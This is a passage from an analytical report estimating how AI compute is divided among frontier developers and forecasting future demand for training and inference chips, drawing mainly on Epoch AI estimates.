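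The best evidence for the internal half is an expense line that Alphabet, Google's parent, says consists mainly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research and development. The line also includes salaries and some legal and charitable costs, but TPUs cost Google much less than OpenAI pays for rented chips, so DeepMind could have had as much research compute as OpenAI for less money. Epoch AI infers something like a million H100e for research. Consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot would add to that.

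SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that DeepMind uses about 40% of all Google's computing capacity for training. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement. Training at DeepMind is not part of Cloud, so it would take up four-fifths of the half that Google uses internally. That would leave only a tenth of Google's total for consumer use of Gemini, advertising, YouTube, maps and all other internal uses. Either the 40% is too high or the two figures measure different things.

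Meta has no cloud business, and its main alternative use for AI chips is its recommendation systems. These are valuable enough to compete with chatbots for chips, since Meta sells more than $200 billion of advertising a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta gave AI recommendations much of the credit for a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

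Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders, rather than to generative AI. The recommenders' share of AI spending is still unclear, because capital spending also pays for things unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the budget goes to AI and 51% to the core business. The core business's share would include the 30% not spent on AI, leaving 21% of the budget for recommenders, or 30% of AI spending. If the core business received much more than 51%, the recommenders' share would be much higher.

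Other evidence suggests that Meta splits its AI compute roughly evenly between its AI laboratory and other uses. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 to the laboratory, and the podcast estimate of 50–60% for recommenders implies a similar split. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, about 15% of its AI compute at the time. It then spent heavily on recruiting researchers in 2025 and promised them industry-leading compute, so the laboratory's share probably rose. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is just over 50%, with a range of 33% to 80%. Applying the median to Meta's 1.72 million running H100e gives about 890,000 for the laboratory, and chips rented from cloud companies bring the total to about one million.

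Even if Google and Meta disclosed their splits, the estimates would remain uncertain because the upper limit on the number of chips each company had running is about 1.7 times the lower limit. That ratio is about the same as for OpenAI's whole estimate. Disclosure would remove the extra uncertainty from the splits, which currently leaves it unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute.

### The world stock and the five developers' share

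Epoch AI estimates the world stock by adding up the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed in recent years. It leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract retired chips, though these would be few compared with recent sales. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips was about the same, but only by coincidence, because older chips slower than the H100 roughly balance newer, faster ones.

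Some of these chips were still in warehouses or half-built data centres. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were roughly those companies had bought by September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million H100e were running.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026, before completing its detailed estimates, that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, and the later figures support this. If all five developers were at their upper limits, they would have 8.8 million, or 55%, but this is unlikely unless the estimates share an error.

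The conclusion is less certain if installation takes two quarters. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e would then be 51% of the world's 12 million, but the longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta. Correcting for that lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%. Microsoft may have used up to another 0.44 million to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which would bring the share to about half.

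The count also leaves out some frontier developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far, which Epoch AI says is because it knows the American industry better. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, and outsiders know little about how many chips those teams use.

### What the rest of the chips do

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that do not use all of them for their own models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the total, and that Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The five American companies, often called hyperscalers, rent chips to customers, run their own AI laboratories and add AI to existing products such as search and advertising. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the ranking of these uses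 is "quite unclear".

At the end of 2025, Google was using an estimated 0.7 million H100e internally for purposes other than DeepMind's, and Meta an estimated 0.8 million for its core business. Together that is roughly 10% of the running stock of 16 million H100e. The five frontier developers used 38%, which leaves about 52%, or 8.3 million H100e, for other uses. Recommenders are important at Meta, but they can explain only a small part of the computing power that frontier developers do not use.

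Nobody has published a breakdown of that 8.3 million. Much of it must be cloud capacity that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and specialist companies such as CoreWeave rent to smaller customers. Epoch AI suggests that these customers include second- and third-tier language-model developers and companies serving open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The remainder also includes Microsoft's and Amazon's internal use, chips owned by Chinese companies, and computing power used for non-language models, such as those for images and biology.

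### Growth of the world stock and the leading fleets

The world stock tripled in 2025, and the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. These figures imply a stock of about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew about six-fold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

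The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of additions, because recent purchases make up most of the total. This explains why Epoch AI's *AI chip production* found total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year from 2022, while the latest annual figure is 2.6-fold. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and sales may have paused before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments of Google's chips accelerated at the same time. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

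The computing capacity of the five leading developers grew faster than the world stock in 2025. Together they had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, or 22% of all the chips sold by then, and their share was 31% a year later. OpenAI's capacity in H100e roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, a 17-fold increase overall. Its power capacity grew more slowly, tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. The earlier figures are less reliable, particularly for Google and Meta, where Epoch AI had even less evidence on how the companies divided their chips.

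### Could OpenAI and Anthropic take a much larger share?

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may absorb much more of the world's compute within a few years. The two had about 15–20% of the running stock at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world stock triples, their share after *t* years is:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

This gives 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five. The calculation depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates, which newer data make hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from November 2026, puts growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. A dollar usually buys about 30% more compute each year, so OpenAI's capacity would grow about 3.9-fold a year, against 2.6-fold for the world, and its share would double in less than two years. But the price of a chip-hour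 rose about 30% in early 2026. If higher prices cancelled the usual gain, OpenAI's capacity would grow only 3-fold a year, and its share would take almost five years to double.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have the means to keep buying computing power. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's data-centre plans to argue that finance is unlikely to be the first limit. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected that compute would become more concentrated, with the largest two or three developers holding shares of 15–20%, compared with about 11% for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

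However, the chips that other companies use are not all available to frontier developers, because long contracts cover much of the capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. This raised Anthropic's share of world compute but not the five developers' combined share, since the chips had previously belonged to SpaceXAI's fleet. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the rate on long contracts in August 2025.

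Leading developers can also increase their share of the world's AI chips only until others have few left. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that four-fold annual growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

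## What drives demand for training, and how is it forecast?

Forecasters estimate future demand for training in two ways. Trend extrapolation extends the past growth of the largest final training runs. The budget method starts with a developer's total future spending on research compute and estimates the share that final runs will take. Final runs take only a minority of research compute, so the two methods can produce quite different estimates of how many chips a developer will need.

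### Extending the trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026). The 90% interval is four- to six-fold a year. Estimates depend on the starting year and on which models analysts include. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated recent growth at four- to five-fold a year, but four-fold for the largest models since 2018, when growth had slowed.

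Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth rate to each factor, mainly using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the total growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
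|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |

The three medians multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors. For models with complete data, the product of the three factors grew 4.3-fold. Better utilisation may also have contributed to the growth, but Epoch AI had only 22 estimates of it and left it out.

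Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A developer that starts a long run commits itself to today's chips and methods, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r* and that the model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of length *T* has to start *T* earlier, so its useful output is proportional to:

*T* × e^(−*rT*)

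This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ *r*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve three-fold a year and chips' performance per dollar 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. So *r* is 1.4 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median. Its data since 2020 show run lengths growing 1.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run lengths then stop growing and nothing else changes, five-fold annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold.

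The simplest forecast multiplies a recent run by the growth rate once for each year. Starting from Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the calculation for three years later is:

largest run in July 2028 = 5×10²⁶ × (annual growth)³

| Annual growth | Assumption | Increase over three years | Largest run in July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× | Five-fold trend, but runs stop getting longer | 46× | 2.3×10²⁸ FLOP |
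| 4× | Lower limit of the interval | 64× | 3.2×10²⁸ FLOP |
| 5× | Central estimate | 125× | 6.3×10²⁸ FLOP |
| 6× | Upper limit of the interval | 216× | 1.1×10²⁹ FLOP |

After three years, the interval's upper limit is 3.4 times its lower limit. An error in the starting value widens the range further. If Grok 4 used anywhere from a third to three times the compute Epoch AI estimates, the forecast could be anywhere from 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP, a factor of 30.

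Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) builds its forecast from three inputs: spending on hardware for the largest training run, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which requires a $200 billion cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building and then stop raising their spending, so the largest cluster costs $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors fund a $1 trillion cluster because they expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the original assumptions implied an unreasonable demand for power in 2030.

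OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gives a basis for estimating what such sums could buy. Epoch AI estimates that it holds 1.02 million H100e and cost $31.2 billion. Running at 35% of its 16-bit peak, the site could do 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A $200 billion cluster would cost 6.4 times as much. If performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year until the start of 2030, that cluster could do about 1.7×10²⁹ FLOP in an 8.6-month run. The same calculation gives 2.5×10²⁸ FLOP for $30 billion and 8×10²⁹ for $1 trillion. The forecast therefore varies by a factor of 33 depending on spending, far more than the interval around the historical trend suggests.

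### How extrapolation did on GPT-5

GPT-5 is a useful test because it broke OpenAI's pattern of scaling up roughly 100-fold with each generation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Five-fold annual growth from there would give about 10²⁷ FLOP for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* arrives at the same figure from OpenAI's 100-fold pattern.

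GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whose total is uncertain. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed ranges for chip numbers and dates. The midpoints of those ranges imply about 2×10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, inferred from benchmark scores, was only 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, but that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tests it on models with known compute. If 2×10²⁶ is about right, the forecast for GPT-5 was at least five times too high, and the compute used in OpenAI's flagship runs grew at most 2.5-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

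Extrapolation was much more accurate for the industry as a whole. Grok 4 appeared a month before GPT-5, and its 5×10²⁶ FLOP of training compute implies growth of 3.9-fold a year since GPT-4, just under the lower limit of the interval. The trend describes the largest training run by any developer, and that run may not produce the best model. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

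Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to a better return on extra spending for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer use about a tenth as much pretraining compute without losing performance, though it calls this a rough figure based on limited data.

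OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that it didn't have time. Larger models run more slowly in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, each increase in scale requires new experiments, and good training tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

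Chips were also scarce. Transformer reports that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, called "pretty irresponsible". The share may have been higher, because at 35% utilisation the run needs about 800 million H100-hours, nearly all that OpenAI's estimated 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 could supply in 90 days.

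Some people in the industry concluded instead that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify the extra compute. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many users, and Grok 4 had no clear lead over models trained with less compute. If diminishing returns were the main reason for OpenAI's smaller runs, OpenAI should have kept them small. But in September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. By one estimate, it was rising ten-fold every four months. At that rate it grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, after which tripling it takes as much additional compute as tripling pretraining.

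### Runs in 2026

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, almost certainly confirmed that prediction. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. If Astra's 100,000 chips were GB200s running at 35% utilisation, they would have matched GPT-4.5's estimated total training compute in under a month.

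OpenAI has given no FLOP total for Astra, and no reliable public estimate exists for it or for the other leading models of 2026. *GPT-6*, a web page that collects details of the model, dates pretraining to roughly January to July 2026 and lists a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. Six months on 100,000 GB200s would use about 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP. Five-fold growth from Grok 4 would have put the largest run of September 2026 at 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP, and the same chips would need 14 months to do that much.

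The apparent slowdown depends partly on how analysts count operations. Our World in Data notes that Epoch AI's database treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. The chips run twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so if OpenAI trained Astra entirely that way, the total could be 2.7×10²⁷ operations, consistent with four-fold growth. OpenAI may also have used far more than 100,000 chips, or another developer may have done a larger run without announcing it.

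Forecasts of cost have been more accurate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs, including staff, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At $2 per H100e-hour, 100,000 GB200s cost about $12 million a day, so the cost of training Astra would have passed $1 billion in under three months.

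The next training runs will have more chips. PC Gamer reports that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Even so, 400,000 GB200s running for 8.6 months at 35% utilisation would perform about 8×10²⁷ FLOP, less than the 1.25×10²⁸ that the five-fold trend requires by July 2027.

### Starting from the research budget

The budget method turns money into FLOP with the same conversion that Denain and Wu used, but in the other direction:

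FLOP in final runs = research spending × final-run share ÷ price per chip-hour × FLOP per chip-hour

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of its spending on final training runs. Its compute bill reached almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If two-thirds still went to research and internal use, that would be about $26 billion. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai used between 10% and 23% of their research compute for final runs, and the same share would be $2.6–6 billion for Anthropic. At $2 per H100e-hour and 30% utilisation, this would buy 1.4–3.2×10²⁷ FLOP a year for all the models the company releases. Anthropic could roughly match the extrapolated 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP only by spending the entire upper estimate on a single run.

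The price is the least reliable input, because about half of Anthropic's bill that quarter was for short-term compute at a premium. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google seems to be paying SpaceX, the same money would buy less than half as much compute.

For longer-term forecasts, the share of research compute used for final runs matters as much as the growth of spending. If every year a developer triples its research spending and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, its research compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If the share used for final runs halved over three years, final runs would grow only 3.3-fold a year, and a forecaster who looked only at them would underestimate the demand for research chips. GPT-5 is the extreme case, since its final run shrank while OpenAI's research budget grew.

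### Why research budgets grow

Developers test their methods extensively before a large run, because a bad choice can waste months of chip time. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a developer wants to know its algorithms are right before making the large commitment. The compute used for testing depends on how many ideas a developer tries and at what scale. A developer that tests 50 ideas, each at 2% of the size of the planned run, uses as much compute on tests as on the run itself. If results from small tests don't carry over to large models, the tests have to grow with the run.

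Bigger data centres make this possible. GPT-4's training run took a large part of OpenAI's chips in 2022, but a single experiment can now be that large. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 runs of that size every month, about ten times as many as the largest site could do in late 2025.

Reinforcement learning raises the budget further because developers have to find out which tasks, scoring rules and settings work, and each trial requires the model to produce many attempts. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which replaces or supplements human text in training. Denain and Wu count generating this data among the exploratory costs outside the final run. Epoch AI asks whether, when a large model writes the data for a smaller one, the compute that trained the large model should count towards the smaller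 one. If analysts leave it out, a developer could do a very large run, use that model only to generate training data, and appear to have cut its training compute.

AI agents that write code and run experiments are the newest driver and the hardest to forecast. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling every month. If that lasted a year, use worth $1 million a month would grow to about $4 billion a month, so the growth must slow soon. Agents need chips for their own inference and more for the experiments they start. Staff time used to limit how many ideas a developer could test, but with cheap agents the main limit is the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists substantial automation of research among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

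### Limits on a single run

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether four-fold annual growth in training runs could last until 2030. It examined the supply of power, the output of chip factories, the stock of training data, and the "latency wall", the minimum time that each step of training takes however many chips a developer adds. As The Decoder reported, Epoch AI judged runs of up to 2×10²⁹ FLOP feasible by the end of the decade, about 10,000 times GPT-4's total, with power and chips as the main obstacles. (Chip factories limit the whole industry's supply, a separate matter from how much one run can use.)

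A run of that size is still far beyond any existing site. Over 8.6 months at 35% utilisation, it would need about 26 million H100e, which is 25 times Abilene's capacity and more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At Abilene's efficiency, 9 gigawatts would power about 11 million H100e. To fit the run within that power, chips would have to do 2.3 times as much work per watt by 2030, a somewhat larger improvement than from the H100 to the GB200.

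Power and construction at a single site now look like the tightest limits on training runs before 2029. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record capacity of a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year, so the compute for a run at one site would grow 4.6-fold a year, very close to the historical trend in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer that trains at one site can expect growth of only 3.3-fold a year.

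Because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, analysts can already identify most of the sites that could host the largest training runs in 2028. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest known site, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects no clearly bigger one until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. An 8.6-month training run using all of Hyperion at 35% utilisation would reach 2.9×10²⁸ FLOP and finish in autumn 2028. That is a little below the July 2028 forecast based on four-fold annual growth, and less than half of the forecast based on five-fold growth.

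Developers can train one model across several linked sites if the connections are fast enough for the clusters to keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google and OpenAI have already done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Transformer describes such training as less efficient, so a run too large for one site would be more expensive but still possible. Two or three linked sites could close the gap between the five-fold trend and what Hyperion could do alone.

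Of the constraints on training, data has changed the most since 2024. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data have made developers less dependent on human text, but they now need large numbers of well-designed training tasks. Epoch AI gave a shortage of these tasks as one reason for GPT-5's limited scale. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that natural text and investors' ability to keep raising spending will both run out around 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. It also suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, in which case more of it would not make up for a lack of text. On this view, the industry would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute.

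The funding part of this argument looks weaker now that Anthropic's revenue has grown 14-fold in a year, though the argument's proposed test is still three years away. The data part is harder for outsiders to judge, because developers don't publish how much of a new model's improvement comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

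## What drives demand for inference, and how is it forecast?

A developer chooses the size of its training runs, but demand for inference depends on how much other people, and increasingly other programs, use the finished models. Forecasters estimate this demand in two ways. The usage method counts the tokens that users request and calculates how many chips are needed to process them. The spending method divides what a company spends to serve its models by the price of a chip-hour. On recent data, the usage method gives far lower chip estimates, mostly because outsiders do not know how much compute a leading model needs for each token.

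### Counting tokens

The usage method multiplies four quantities and divides by what a chip can deliver:

H100e needed = (users × requests per user per second × tokens per request × FLOP per token) ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

For example, Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, but the company gave no figure for daily use (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Suppose each user sends five requests a day, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. These requests would be slightly longer than the average on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

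Google does not publish the FLOP per token either, so the example borrows the design of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, or 64 billion FLOP per token in all. (Relating each token to the text before it takes further operations, which this example ignores.)

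1 billion × 5 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 58,000 requests per second

58,000 × 9,000 tokens × 64 billion FLOP ≈ 3.3×10¹⁹ FLOP per second

3.3×10¹⁹ ÷ (1.979×10¹⁵ × 20%) ≈ 84,000 H100e

At 5% utilisation the answer is about 340,000 H100e. Utilisation is hard to estimate because chips spend much of their time during inference waiting for memory. In the first stage of a request, called prefill, the chips process the whole input at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decoding, they write the response one token at a time, and for every token they have to fetch both the model's weights and a stored summary of the text so far, called the KV cache, from memory. Fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so providers handle many requests in one batch, and a single pass over the weights adds a token to every response.

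Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Larger batches increase throughput until the rack serves about 870 users at once, when the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit. In theory, the rack produces 640,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI lowered this estimate to 400,000 after comparing its model with 111 test runs of an earlier version of Kimi, which implied that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

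The output column below scales this up to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The other columns follow from the length of the requests.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Share of these chips needed for Google's tokens | Share needed for all providers' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
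| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 0.7% | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 0.8% | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion | 1.9% | 8% |

The last two columns use Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second and an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion a second. Both counts very likely include input as well as output tokens. Epoch AI concluded that the chips could serve the world's tokens at the two shorter request lengths but not at the longest. It seems to have compared the full 5 billion with output capacity alone, although it first converted Google's count into output tokens. If the 5 billion is converted the same way, the chips have ample capacity at every length.

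### Google's token volumes

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all products in 2024, roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew 49-fold in the first year and nearly seven-fold in the second. Extending the first year's growth rate would have produced a forecast of about 24 quadrillion a month for May 2026, more than seven times the actual number.

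Growth at that pace partly reflects Google's own product decisions. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users. People do not have to ask for these summaries, so Google can change the total by showing them more or less often, even if what users want stays the same.

Traffic through Google's programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers build its models into their own software, is closer to a measure of customer demand. It made up about a quarter of Google's tokens in May 2026. It grew about 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion. In the most recent quarter it rose 40%, which would compound to 3.8-fold over a year. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that token demand was growing roughly ten-fold a year, while the capacity to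 serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. That demand estimate now looks too high for Google, though other providers may be growing faster.

### More tokens for each task

Growth in the number of users explains only part of the growth in demand. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that daily users of the Gemini app had tripled in a year, while Google's total tokens grew nearly seven-fold over a similar period. The two figures cover different products, but they suggest that each user now accounts for more tokens. Requests have also become longer. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are about three times as long as traditional search queries.

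Reasoning models produce more output tokens because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and the provider has to compute every step even if the user sees only the final answer. Agents use many more tokens still, because they call the model again after each action. Quartz (2026) reports a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat.

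The arithmetic of an agent's loop explains how the number gets so large. At each step the agent sends the model everything that has happened so far. If it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every step adds 2,000, the total input over *n* steps is:

10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A 50-step task takes about 3 million input tokens and a 100-step task about 11 million, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input.

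Most of those tokens are repeats. If the provider keeps the KV cache from one step to the next, the chips need to process only the new text, which over fifty steps is 108,000 tokens, or less than 4% of the count. The token counts a provider publishes can therefore rise much faster than the amount of arithmetic its chips do. Caching puts more load on memory, however, because the cache must be stored between steps and read for each token the chips write. According to SemiAnalysis, long agent conversations strain the chips' fast memory so much that operators move caches to slower storage and send each conversation to the machines that already hold its text.

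Epoch AI looked at today's heaviest users to estimate how far agents could push demand. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is roughly a million output tokens per person per day if inputs were 25 times as long as outputs. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If all the software engineers who use AI daily, about 47% of some 30 million, used tokens at these rates, they would need 0.2 billion output tokens a second at Meta's rate or 4 billion at Apple's limit. The GB200 and GB300 chips could supply even the higher figure at medium request lengths, but only 0.5 billion tokens a second at the longest.

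The upper end of that range is an allowance rather than measured use, and few engineers are likely to reach it every day. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* later used the supply of memory to estimate how many agents could run at once. If all the memory shipped through 2027 went to agents, with none left for research or any other kind of AI, it could run 33 to 171 million at once on frontier models, or one to six for every software engineer in the world. On efficient open models, it could run billions.

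### Working back from the bill

The spending method needs only two inputs:

average H100e = serving cost ÷ (price per H100e-hour × hours in the period)

Dividing Anthropic's $2.38 billion cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 by an assumed price of $1.50 per H100e-hour gives about 1.6 billion H100e-hours. That equals about 365,000 H100e running constantly for the half-year's 4,344 hours. The estimate is inversely proportional to the assumed price.

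| Price per H100e-hour | Where the price comes from | H100e-hours | Average H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Upper limit of Google's own cost for TPUs | 2.38 billion | 548,000 |
| $1.30 | Rent on long contracts, August 2025 | 1.83 billion | 421,000 |
| $1.50 | Assumption | 1.59 billion | 365,000 |
| $2.07 | OpenAI's implied average, 2025 | 1.15 billion | 265,000 |
| $4.50 | Google's apparent price from SpaceX, 2026 | 0.53 billion | 122,000 |

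Anthropic's total compute bill can be used to check the assumed price of $1.50 per H100e per hour. At that price, the $8.945 billion bill for the half-year would pay for an average of 1.37 million H100e. That fits well with Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.19 million at the start of the period, plus the 280,000 or so that Anthropic rented from SpaceX in May. A price of $1.00 would imply 2.06 million H100e and $4.50 only 460,000, neither of which matches the fleet. But the check only tests the average price across all of Anthropic's chips, and the ones that serve customers may cost more or less than the rest.

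The calculation leaves out free access to Claude, which could add as many as 98,000 H100e, and all the inference that Anthropic books as research. Any customer support or payment fees included in cost of revenue would inflate the result.

Free users matter more at OpenAI. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated the company's serving cost from its revenue:

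serving cost = revenue × (1 − gross margin) = $13.1 billion × 67% ≈ $8.8 billion

At $2.07 per H100e-hour, that spending equals about 485,000 H100e on average through 2025, a little over half of the fleet. About $4.5 billion of it went to serving paying users, according to The Information, and Sevilla and colleagues put free users' share at 40–50%. They think OpenAI recorded the compute for free users under sales and marketing in the first half of 2025. If so, a forecast based only on cost of revenue would miss nearly half of the inference.

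Forecasting with this method requires predicting both revenue and margins, and margins can change quickly. If Anthropic's margin had stayed at its early-2025 level of 12% while its revenue grew 14-fold, the company would have spent about $14 billion on serving in the first half of 2026, six times the amount it reported.

### Why the two methods disagree

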